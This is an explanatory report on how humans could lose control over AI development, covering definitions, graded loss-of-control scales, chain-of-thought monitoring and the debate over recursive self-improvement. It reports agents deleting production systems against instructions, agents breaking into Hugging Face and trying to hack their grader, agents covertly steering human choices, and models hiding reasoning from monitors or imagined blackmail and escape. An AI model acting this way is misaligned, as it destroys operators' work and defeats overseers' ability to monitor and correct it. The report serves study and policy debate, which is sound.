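# Losing human control over AI development: how near the danger is and what institutions could do about it

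## What losing control over AI development means

Control over AI development is people's ability to understand, decide and halt what AI companies train next. In 2026, researchers and heads of AI companies argued that people could soon lose this control because AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. The companies concerned are the frontier developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others), which train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. A model is the trained program. An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a code editor or a web browser, to carry out a task of many steps with little supervision.

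The phrase "loss of control" can refer to two different problems. People can lose control of a system, meaning they can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop a particular model or group of agents. This can range from a lapse that an engineer ends in minutes to a permanent loss. People can also lose control of development, the process that produces successive systems and determines what each can do. Most definitions in law and research concern systems. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) quotes a warning from OpenAI about development, that careless automation of AI research could end in "humans losing practical control over AI development".

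### How control can go while every system obeys

A hypothetical company has forty researchers and several thousand AI agents, each of which follows its instructions and stops on command. In January the researchers choose the experiments and the agents write the code. The code is good, so by spring the researchers also ask the agents to suggest experiments, and approve the ones they like. By summer there are more suggestions than anyone can read, so a second set of agents ranks and summarises them. In December the company is about to train a new model, and someone asks why it has this design, what the alternatives were and whether it is safe to trust it with more than the last one. The researchers have only the agents' summaries to answer with. No agent has disobeyed, and the researchers could still switch everything off, but the research would then stop because none of them still understands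 how it works. They approve the new model, as they always have, but can no longer judge it for themselves.

The story is invented, but some evidence supports its mechanism. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 14 practitioners from AI security, intelligence work and related fields. It reports that as agents prove useful, people check their output less critically, lose track of what they have done, and hand over authority they never meant to give. This is expert judgement about institutions in general, and nobody measured it inside an AI company. A trial at Anthropic, which Pistillo and colleagues cite, provides firmer evidence on a narrower question. In the trial, 86% of the time, the human participants chose the option that their AI agent had secret instructions to favour. Those agents were steering on purpose, so the result is weak evidence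 about honest ones. But it suggests that human approval may be worth little when an agent has prepared the choice.

A definition of control makes it easier to say what the forty researchers have lost. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) criticise the literature on losing control for rarely defining the term. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, which comes whatever anyone does, or the winning of a fair lottery, which no method achieves reliably. The definition draws on control theory, the engineering of devices such as thermostats that keep a quantity at a chosen level, but they deliberately broadened it to cover schools, firms and governments as well.

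On this account control has four requirements:

- Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and to change them later.
- There must be a working loop of sensing what is going on, deciding what to do and intervening.
- The means must be large enough for whatever disturbs the plan. A thermostat is no use with a heater too small for the winter. The cybernetician Ross Ashby called this requisite variety.
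- The goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole, as a delivery company needs drivers who aim to arrive on time.

In the invented company, the agents' goals still match the company's, at least task by task, but the other elements of control have weakened. The researchers no longer seriously revise the goals, they see the work only through summaries, and forty people cannot absorb the results of several thousand agents. So an AI company could make each agent do as it should, which is the aim of much safety research, and still lose control of where the research is going.

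The drawback of this definition is its breadth. Chin and colleagues count a court swamped with AI-generated fake evidence as a case of people losing control, and they accept that losses of control in their sense have long existed. Their framework helps people identify what control they have lost, but not judge how alarmed to be.

### Three grades of loss

The usual reference for that is a scale from Apollo Research, which tests AI models and has done such work with both OpenAI and Anthropic. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) starts from the disagreement among official definitions. One of its examples is a coding agent that wiped a company's production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify,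 or shut down a model", and this incident arguably qualifies. The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts wrote for governments, reserves the term for systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The incident falls far short of that standard because people easily regained control.

Stix and colleagues proposed grading loss of control by degree instead of setting a single threshold. They read 130 works, found 40 scenarios of lost control in them, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate their economic cost. They rated each scenario by its severity (how many people it harms, and how badly) and its persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), using economic cost as a proxy for both.

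| Grade | What it covers | Where the boundary lies |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain | Below about $1.4 billion in damage |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering, hard to contain but possible, perhaps at great cost | Above that sum and short of existential catastrophe |
| Strict loss of control | Maximally severe and permanent events, such as human extinction | Existential catastrophe |

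The $1.4 billion figure comes from a 2011 exercise in which the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies defined what counts as a national event. The wiped database was a deviation. Bollinger and colleagues describe a December 2025 incident that was very probably another. A coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, given a routine bug to fix, chose to delete and rebuild the live environment as the most efficient course, causing a 13-hour outage. Scenarios in the bounded grade include disrupted infrastructure and engineered pandemics.

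The scale is less precise than its dollar figures make it look. All 12 scenarios cost at least $30 billion, so none falls in the lowest grade. Each scenario also has the same cost estimate on both axes, which leaves no room for a loss that costs little but is irreversible. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are not exact. Pistillo and colleagues, some of whom worked on the earlier scale, call the incidents of 2026 "bounded", including the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That is their own classification, and a reader going by money alone would need a cost estimate to check it.

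The scale has a larger gap for this subject. It grades events by the harm they do, and it leaves out the gradual disempowerment of people because the outcome is too uncertain to grade. The invented company would not appear on the scale because, although its researchers have lost a great deal of control by December, no harm has resulted so far.

### How a frontier model is made, and where people decide

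Training has two main parts. In pre-training, a program with a vast number of adjustable values predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data, and adjusts the values after each error. A run can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), and it ties up very expensive hardware. People choose the design and the data, and somebody senior has to approve the expense. In post-training, the model learns to be useful and to behave. It studies examples of good answers and attempts tasks such as solving mathematics problems or writing code, while the training software reinforces whatever led to success. People decide what counts as success, and a careless choice teaches the model to pass the check without doing the job.

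The next stage is testing, which in practice overlaps with training. Staff and outside evaluators examine what the model can do, such as whether it could help someone break into computer networks, and how it behaves, such as whether it deceives its users. People decide which tests to run, what result is too dangerous, and whether the safeguards are adequate. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company has since set out to rewrite, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the result. If a model reaches the "High" level of dangerous capability, the company must have adequate safeguards in place before deploying it. At the "Critical" level, safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not the company plans to release the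 model.

The next stage is internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before public release or without one. Pistillo and colleagues report Anthropic's own count of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at the company at any one time in August 2026. Managers decide what the agents may access, how much computing power they may use without asking permission, and how closely anyone watches them. Outsiders see little of this. This stage matters most for control over AI development because the model is now helping to build the next one.

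Public release, if it happens, is the last step. The company decides who gets access, with what restrictions, and later whether to withdraw or replace the model.

AI systems already take part in every stage of AI development. They write research code, generate and filter training data, judge answers during post-training, and summarise test results. Pistillo and colleagues divide what a company can hand over to AI into the work itself, the review of the work, and the decisions. In their reading of the companies' public statements, companies have handed over nearly all of the work and are now handing over the review, while people have kept the most control over the decisions. People still set the broad direction of research and make the decisions that would be hard to undo if wrong: whether to start a costly training run, scale up an experiment, deploy a model inside or outside the company,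 or loosen the monitoring of agents. It is unclear which of these decisions the companies have promised to keep in human hands however capable the agents become.

Keeping the power to make decisions may not be enough if people no longer do the rest of the research. Chan and colleagues point out that people who take less part in research lose opportunities to find faults and, with time, the expertise to recognise them. A director who has not reviewed an experiment in two years can still veto the next training run, but she would have trouble knowing when she should.

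### Alignment and self-improvement

Whether that matters depends in part on alignment, the work of making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers intend. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree". Losing control of a system can turn into losing control of development when a misaligned model is part of the research process. Such a model could tamper with the data that trains its successor, or with the tests that ought to catch the fault, whereas a misaligned model that only answers customers' questions can do harm only through its answers.

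Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which then build still better ones. Companies use the term in both a weak and a strong sense, which causes a good deal of confusion. In the weak sense, AI speeds up AI development, which has plainly begun. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) uses this sense when it reports "early signs" of recursive self-improvement. In the strong sense, AI systems design and develop their successors by themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says of this "We are not there yet", and adds that it is not inevitable. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had, by its own measure, reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. This is self-improvement only in the weak sense. An intelligence explosion would go further, with the process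 feeding on itself and compressing years of AI progress into months or less.

Alan Turing raised the idea in 1951, when he told an audience in Manchester that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them at some stage to take control. In 1966 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described a mechanism. He argued that designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every such task "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He added a condition that people quote less often, that the machine be docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. For decades only a small circle of theorists discussed the argument, and they had no machine to test it on. It reached a wide public with the 2023 open letter calling for a pause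 in training. In May 2026 Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) compared Good's sentence with the working practice of AI companies, while noting that people were still in the loop. The paper by Chan and colleagues, which had appeared by September, has 22 authors, including the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose employers are trying to automate AI research, are also authors.

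People who take the subject seriously disagree about how near the danger is and what to do about it. The first disagreement is largely about whether AI systems will take over research judgement as they have taken over coding, and whether the resulting gain in speed would lead to further gains or fade. The second is about whether any company or country can slow down alone, and whether it could check that others had slowed down too. A view on one question does not settle the other. Someone who thinks the danger is decades away may still want inspectors inside the companies in case the forecast is wrong, while someone who expects it next year may oppose a halt because they think less careful developers would carry on.

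## The case that control could be lost within a few years

The argument for a near danger has five premises. In its strongest form it runs:

1. AI systems take over most AI research within a few years.
2. With AI systems doing the research, AI progress speeds up.
3. People who no longer do the research lose the occasions to find faults in it and, in time, the expertise.
4. Misaligned AI systems could then corrupt their successors, or act outside the computers that their operators control.
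5. Once the process is under way, the time in which anyone could stop or correct it runs out.

Chan and colleagues come closest to stating all five. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had set out much of the case in June 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave his own reasons for alarm in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*. All four documents have authors who work for the companies building these systems. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic published its June account while preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. Investors may like to hear that a product has begun to improve itself, so outsiders need to check the companies' claims about speed.

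### AI systems take over the research, and progress speeds up

Chan and colleagues think AI systems are "on track to automate most AI R&D work" in the next few years, and perhaps all of it. They expect AI research to be automated before most other work because it happens almost entirely on computers, many of its results are easy to score, and AI companies know their own workflows better than anyone else's. The first company to automate it also gains a large advantage over competitors.

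Anthropic argues that great ideas arrive years apart, and that in between most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Its model, Claude, is good at that kind of work, and Anthropic concludes that "the human role is narrowing at each step". Amodei (2026) had gone further in January, writing in *The Adolescence of Technology* that a feedback loop was gathering speed and that AI might be "only 1–2 years away" from building its next generation autonomously.

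All of these predictions extrapolate from a trend. Fortune reported that in September, people still had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours. High-level planning was a very small share of the work researchers delegated. Full recursive self-improvement was still not possible at the end of November, according to a Bulgarian news report, *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

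AI progress could speed up because a better AI system is in effect a larger and faster research staff, which can then build an even better one. Chan and colleagues focus on software improvements because a company can use an improved model for research almost at once, whereas better chips take years to design and manufacture.

Amodei writes that "since roughly this summer" AI has been advancing "drastically faster", mainly because it is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. This speed-up is the first of two things that changed his mind about slowing down. Some outside support came later, in November, when ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. Punto Informatico's *Dario Amodei* describes what appears to be the same finding: METR, a nonprofit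 that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about double the historical rate, mostly because of AI-assisted research.

Pachocki's wording is more careful than Amodei's. Based on internal results, he has a "strong expectation" that the present speed of progress "could be sustained into recursive self-improvement". A forecast of sustained progress is easier to defend than one of an explosion, and such progress may be enough to make the danger near. He expects the next few years to bring jumps in capability at least as large as the recent ones, and systems that "increasingly drive their own development".

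### How faults could get past people

Small signs of the loss of oversight that Chan and colleagues warn about have already appeared at Anthropic, where Claude writes code faster than people can review it. One employee told coworkers that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This is only one person's remark, but if the argument is right, whole companies will lose track of their work in the same way.

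AI systems could check the work, but Chan and colleagues call reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem, and Pachocki's essay explains much of why. OpenAI relies heavily on chain-of-thought monitoring. A reasoning model writes out its intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. In training, OpenAI rewards the result and tries not to reward or penalize the written steps. A model that plans to cheat therefore has no direct incentive from training to hide the plan, and a monitor that reads the steps may catch it.

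Pachocki reports that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring its models' written reasoning is "progressively diminishing". Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the line between trained and untrained output. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and much more capable when they don't write it down. He hopes to repair the method, for instance by also monitoring activity inside the network, but he expects confidence in monitoring to become a growing constraint on AI progress.

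This makes some of his better news less reassuring. He judged GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the time, to be significantly better aligned than its predecessor. But Chan and colleagues, citing OpenAI's own documentation for Astra, say that recent generations of models have become harder to oversee. When developers can see less of what a model is doing, they have less reason to trust their measurements of how well it behaves.

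Monitoring would matter less if developers could train good behaviour reliably. Pachocki describes two methods in current use and finds a serious weakness in each:

- **Rewarding good conduct.** During training, usually with another AI system as judge, the model earns a reward for acting in line with a written set of principles. This works well on average, but it depends on which situations the training covered. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents kept to a rule against manipulating people and broke out of their assigned task in other ways.
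- **Building on what the model has read.** Developers add texts that encourage good behaviour, or steer the model towards the well-behaved characters it met in pre-training. The effect can wear off when later training pushes the model hard towards difficult goals. It may keep producing thoughts that sound principled while bending them to justify whatever reaches the goal. Pachocki thinks that recent incidents with another company's model probably showed this.

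Both weaknesses concern generalisation, or how a model behaves in situations unlike those it trained on. Pachocki says there is no satisfactory theory of generalisation and that one is unlikely soon without help from more powerful AI. The companies hope to solve alignment with the same automated research that makes the problem urgent.

### Corrupted successors and agents at large

Chan and colleagues describe two ways a misaligned system could escape correction. It could "poison" the development of its successors, or get past containment and act where nobody meant it to.

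AI models could corrupt their successors without plotting to. Anthropic says that today's rare misbehaviour "could compound as the models build their successors", becoming more frequent and less well understood until people lose control. For example, a model grading its successor's answers might slightly favour work that looks finished over work that is finished. The successor would learn that preference and then help train the next model. Anthropic also describes the opposite outcome, in which well-aligned models find safety methods that people have missed, or are wise enough to stop. It says that one of the things it is least certain about is how alignment would turn out under full recursive self-improvement.

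In the other route, agents escape from the company's computers. Chan and colleagues write that more capable agents might keep running elsewhere and form "persistent, difficult-to-contain networks that act against human interests". Pachocki expects some agents to pursue their own objectives and to get help from people by bargaining with, tricking or blackmailing them. Chan and colleagues can cite the Hugging Face break-in as an early case of agents acting out of bounds, but they can only describe how the corruption of successors might happen.

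The break-in is also the second reason Amodei changed his mind. In his account, a swarm of agents acted as a devoted collective, attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the system that graded it. The damage was small, but he argues that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have done catastrophic harm, and that every frontier company should behave as if the incident had happened to it.

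Rivals share at least part of this view. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of unrestrained recursive self-improvement, according to Punto Informatico. Amodei said in November that he did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build the next frontier models without meaningful human oversight and understanding.

### Why the time to act could run out

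Chan and colleagues conclude that "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close". They argue that progress would outpace ordinary policymaking, so governments would have to prepare their responses beforehand. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello to another tree. Anthropic notes that countries took decades to build ways of checking on each other for arms control, and says there isn't that much time for AI.

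Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long worked on the control of AI, thinks the decisive moment may come early and pass unnoticed. Gardels's *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* recounts an interview in which Russell compares how long it will be until AI systems are beyond control with how long people need to learn to control them. If the first is five years and the second is ten, people are already too late unless something changes, even though nothing has gone wrong yet. Russell says most of the people he talks to think this point has passed. However, nobody can measure either length of time, and his account of what others think is not based on a survey.

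Chan and colleagues count loss of control as one of three dangers of an intelligence explosion, and the other two would make it harder to stop. One is that threats could arrive faster than defences. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, ship and inject a vaccine. The other is that institutions could lose the power to intervene. Checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while no one can "vastly out-think and out-execute the others", and a country that fears a rival is about to gain such a lead might strike first.

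They also give reasons why it might go better. AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics or hacking long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give people warning. Experiments, supply chains and regulation would still take time. AI could also speed up safety research, and if rivals caught up quickly, no single actor would get far ahead.

### Which premises make the danger near

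Only the claims about automation and speed imply that the danger is within a few years. The claims about lost expertise and misaligned systems explain how control could be lost, but they would be just as worrying if the handover took half a century. The closing window moves the deadline for action ahead of the harm. Someone who expects the worst in 2032 but thinks the window closes in 2028 has two years to act from late 2026, rather than six.

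The most definite date in Chan and colleagues' paper is mid-2028, when "some tentative extrapolations" suggest that AI systems will be able to carry out research projects that take people months. The extrapolations use data from METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete with about a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. That length doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024, though Anthropic gives the recent figure as four months.

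The result is very sensitive to the choice. Anthropic credits one of its models with 12-hour tasks in about March 2026. Starting there, and counting a working year as 2,000 hours, the trend gives these lengths for June 2028:

| Doubling time | Length of task in June 2028 |
|---|---|
| 3 months (Chan and colleagues, since 2024) | About three working years |
| 4 months (Anthropic) | About eight working months |
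| 7 months (the older trend) | About one working month |

So the forecast of months-long projects still holds at a slower rate than the one Chan and colleagues use, but not if the older trend returns. The forecast also extrapolates far beyond what METR could measure. By Anthropic's own account, its Mythos Preview model had already reached the upper end of that range, at 16 hours or more. And if a system succeeds half the time, somebody has to tell its successes from its failures, which could take a long time after a project of several months.

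Amodei's date is closer. He worries that "in 6–12 months" (March to September 2027, counting from September 2026) a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. This would be a bounded loss of control on the scale of Stix and colleagues.

His prediction requires agents that are more capable and no better behaved, but unlike the full argument, it doesn't require people to have handed over AI research or forgotten how it works. In his scenario, people would lose control of a group of AI systems. They could lose that control in 2027 and still decide what to train next, or they could keep it and lose control of AI development later. Fast progress contributes to both dangers, but a predicted date for one is not evidence about the other.

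In *AI #195*, a November 2026 newsletter, Zvi discussed a warning by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He wrote that if trends continue and nobody slows down, superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year, but also might not.

Amodei argues that "an extra year or two" of alignment work could now greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can see much of what can go wrong in current models. He says slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the chance of disaster depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll, and that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small". Stanton (2026) reported on the essay for Newsweek in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles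 for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

### The warnings from company staff

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years working on pre-training there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had over 150 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026). City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'* quotes his prediction of "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and acquire real power.

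Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that two colleagues still at Anthropic backed him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was "not clearly on track to" do so. Samuel Marks, who leads research on supervising very capable systems, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could come in the next few years, and that more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

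This is good evidence of what these people believe. Coxon's case fits badly with critics' claim that the companies hype their products' dangers to raise their valuations and attract rules that suit them. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. Zvi's newsletter later listed a pledge by Coxon to donate his equity. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless he held shares from elsewhere, perhaps from OpenAI, but on either account he had little to gain from a higher price for Anthropic.

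It is much weaker evidence that the beliefs are true. The Axios journalists urged readers to take the warnings seriously because staff see models before the public does, but they also called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". No outsider can check how Hubinger arrived at 10%. Staff can also be badly wrong about timing. A sceptical reply, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, mentions a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that the company was months from runaway self-improvement. Anthropic's employees are not a random sample of experts, either. Coxon joined because of the company's reputation for safety, according to HCAMag's *Anthropic researcher quits, warning AI could 'kill us all'* (2026), and others who fear AI have presumably done the same.

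Hubinger's 10% estimate also depends on the argument it seems to support. NDTV quotes him as saying that the risk from present models is low, and that he worries about superintelligence "arising from recursive self-improvement". His estimate is therefore not separate evidence for the claims about automation and speed, and if those claims are doubtful, so is the estimate.

His statement that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence is stronger evidence. It is his job to know, the statement reflects badly on his employer, and Pachocki, at a rival company, agrees that no lab's safety work is good enough for "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". This supports the claim that misaligned systems could escape correction, but it doesn't show when that might happen.

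### The weakest link

Chan and colleagues are least sure of the step from automation to acceleration. They say the evidence is mixed on whether a shortage of computing power would hold back progress. They have no empirical data on which research tasks will resist automation, and no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as long training runs would matter. Productivity gains so far have not reached the level that would set off an intelligence explosion, though Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably getting close. They write that self-improving models "could" create an explosion. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, summarised this as "will", but then reported the paper's doubts.

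Anthropic sees the main gap a step earlier, in the research judgement needed to decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. It says it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods can produce this judgement, but argues that progress would accelerate even without it, since each researcher could direct far more work. Judgement may also be just another skill that AI systems lack for a while and then acquire.

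But this reply runs into a difficulty that Anthropic itself describes. When one part of a process speeds up, the slower parts set the pace, and at Anthropic human review is already one of them. Human reviewers hold back the acceleration but keep some understanding of what is going on, and a company gets the full speed only by removing them. Managers decide whether to do that under pressure from competitors who face the same choice, so the claims about speed and lost oversight are more closely linked than a numbered list suggests.

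If AI progress does not accelerate, the argument no longer supports near dates and gives much less reason to think the time to act is running out. The rest of the argument is unaffected. The forty researchers in the hypothetical company lost control over a single year without an intelligence explosion. At a slower pace, the same thing could happen over a decade, with more time for somebody to notice.

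## The case that the danger is distant or wrongly described

Critics of this argument have different reasons for disagreeing. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three beliefs that worried people tend to hold together: that AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, that superintelligence will quickly follow, and that it will transform the world almost as soon as it arrives. A sceptic can reject one of these and accept the rest. Some think today's methods can't produce superintelligence at all. Others expect institutions, or the slowness of experiments, to hold back its effects. Still others mainly object to the attention the subject gets while AI is already doing harm.

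### Present methods will not reach human-level intelligence

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is the best-known proponent of this view. He was Meta's chief AI scientist and now chairs AMI Labs, a company he founded, so he has a commercial stake too. CafeF's *Lấy ví dụ về một đứa trẻ 4 tuổi, “Bố già AI*, a Vietnamese news report from December 2026, sets out his calculation. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) at about three bytes each, or somewhat under 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second to the brain, which also adds up to roughly 100 terabytes. LeCun concludes that text holds only a thin, abstract part of what people know, and that more text won't teach a model what a child learns by watching and handling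 objects, such as how they move and what causes what.

LeCun applied the point in November, after an Anthropic mathematician announced that he had worked out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with Claude, and Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes LeCun's answer that no car can yet drive itself everywhere, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice. The proof was still unverified when Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* appeared a few days later.

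Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) cites a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks AI will have to return to symbolic reasoning, in which a program follows explicit rules.

AI systems may also be too unreliable for long tasks, because small error rates add up. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 200-step task without an error only about 13% of the time, unless it catches its own mistakes. The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted by the writer Derek Thompson, says that AI still cannot do any job that existed in 2022 from start to finish without supervision.

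However, AI doesn't have to drive a car to do AI research. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction and said today's systems mostly replay what people already know, except in mathematics and software development. Those exceptions cover much of AI research. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* includes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that AI research resembles mathematics, where enormous persistence turns up many easy gains. LeCun's calculation also leaves out what models learn from attempting tasks in post-training.

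His view still counts against the broadest claims about systems that outdo people at everything, including physical work. The reliability problem applies directly to AI research, since people had to step in during more than half of the longer tasks that OpenAI's agents completed. But LeCun's assurance that progress will be gradual is less comforting than he suggests, because the forty researchers in the hypothetical company also lost control gradually.

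### AI spreads at the speed of institutions

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a normal technology. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their original essay, puts electricity and the internet in the same category. Such inventions change the world, but only as fast as people find uses for them, learn new skills and rearrange their work. The argument does not depend on AI progress stalling. When GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025 and some of them came round to the pair's position, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, warned that they might not have understood it. An O'Reilly article from 2025 gives an example of slow adoption: fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users, and fewer than 7% of paying ones, had been using its stronger reasoning models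 on a given day. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* (2026) complains that AI may have solved a variant of a great problem in mathematics, while the writer's bank still has no chatbot that can sort out a funds transfer.

In September 2026 Narayanan applied this to AI research, commenting on a chart in which Anthropic rated how much of its own research it had automated. He argued that delegating tasks, automating them, automating a whole process, making faster progress and setting off an intelligence explosion are different things, and that one does not imply the next. He used software as a precedent. People had expected output to explode and engineers to become obsolete once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they ship only moderately faster and still need engineers, and it is unclear whether their users are better off.

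Narayanan expects AI research to go the same way. Companies will hand over to AI whatever they can specify as a task, and people will keep the work in between, which is hard to specify but still essential. He welcomes this human bottleneck because it keeps people in control. His one exception is a closed loop in which AI systems build their successors without people, and he thinks regulators should target that loop rather than limit computing power.

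That exception is new. In the O'Reilly article, Narayanan and Kapoor expected even recursive self-improvement to follow the usual slow pattern. By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) was saying that their framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks it, though he still did not expect a single laboratory breakthrough to put everyone out of work.

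But slow adoption offers little protection inside an AI company, where the people who build the technology are also its first users. The human bottleneck also doesn't stay in place by itself. A professor interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) expected that once people became the bottleneck, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means".

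Narayanan has good reason to say that more AI-written code does not prove faster progress. The loop he fears has not closed, either. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found in October that no disclosed AI system set its own research agenda or designed its own successors. Narayanan and Chan and colleagues fear much the same loss of control but disagree about how soon companies could reach that point. An OpenAI employee takes a similar position in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026). He wants laws to stop companies handing AI development over to AI, but he calls this a relatively narrow risk and worries that rules will end up treating any use of AI to improve AI as dangerous.

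### Discovery has to wait for experiments

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Hendrik Luuk (2026) assumes for the sake of argument that somebody builds a superintelligence, and asks how quickly it could do catastrophic harm. He points out that physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it only in 2012. Archimedes may have been as clever as Einstein, but he could not have discovered relativity without measurements that nobody made for another two thousand years. Luuk works in research at the drug company Pfizer, where even a brilliant idea for a molecule still has to go through synthesis, toxicity tests and years of clinical trials.

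Luuk writes an agent's effect on the world as IKC + KC + C. I stands for intelligence, K for usable knowledge and C for the agent's own control, meaning what its permissions, tools and access let it do. Each runs from 0 to 1. If C is zero, the sum is zero, however intelligent the agent. If I is zero, KC + C remains, which is how a mediocre dictator who commands a state can do enormous harm. Luuk offers the formula as a way to keep track of possible routes to harm and doesn't claim that it's a precise measure.

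He then derives a limit on how much intelligence can speed up discovery. An agent picks one hypothesis after another to test. With probability β, which stands for its intelligence, it picks the best one available. Otherwise it picks at random, and succeeds with probability r, the share of hypotheses that would lead to progress. Its chance of success on each test is therefore

β + (1 − β)r

Luuk gives an ordinary agent a β of 0.1 and a superintelligent one 0.9. If one hypothesis in twenty is good, their chances of picking a good one are 0.145 and 0.905, so the superintelligent agent works about 6.2 times as fast. If half are good, guessing succeeds often enough that the superintelligent agent is only about 1.7 times as fast. As good hypotheses become rarer, the ratio approaches but never exceeds nine (0.9 divided by 0.1).

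He checked this with 3,000 runs of a simulation in which agents work through a hundred linked hypotheses. Physical tests in the simulation take 100 times as long as digital ones, and in some versions the agents also have to wait for permission at approval gates.

| Setting | Ordinary agent's time | Superintelligent agent's time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, no gates | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
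| Digital, with gates | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Physical, no gates | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
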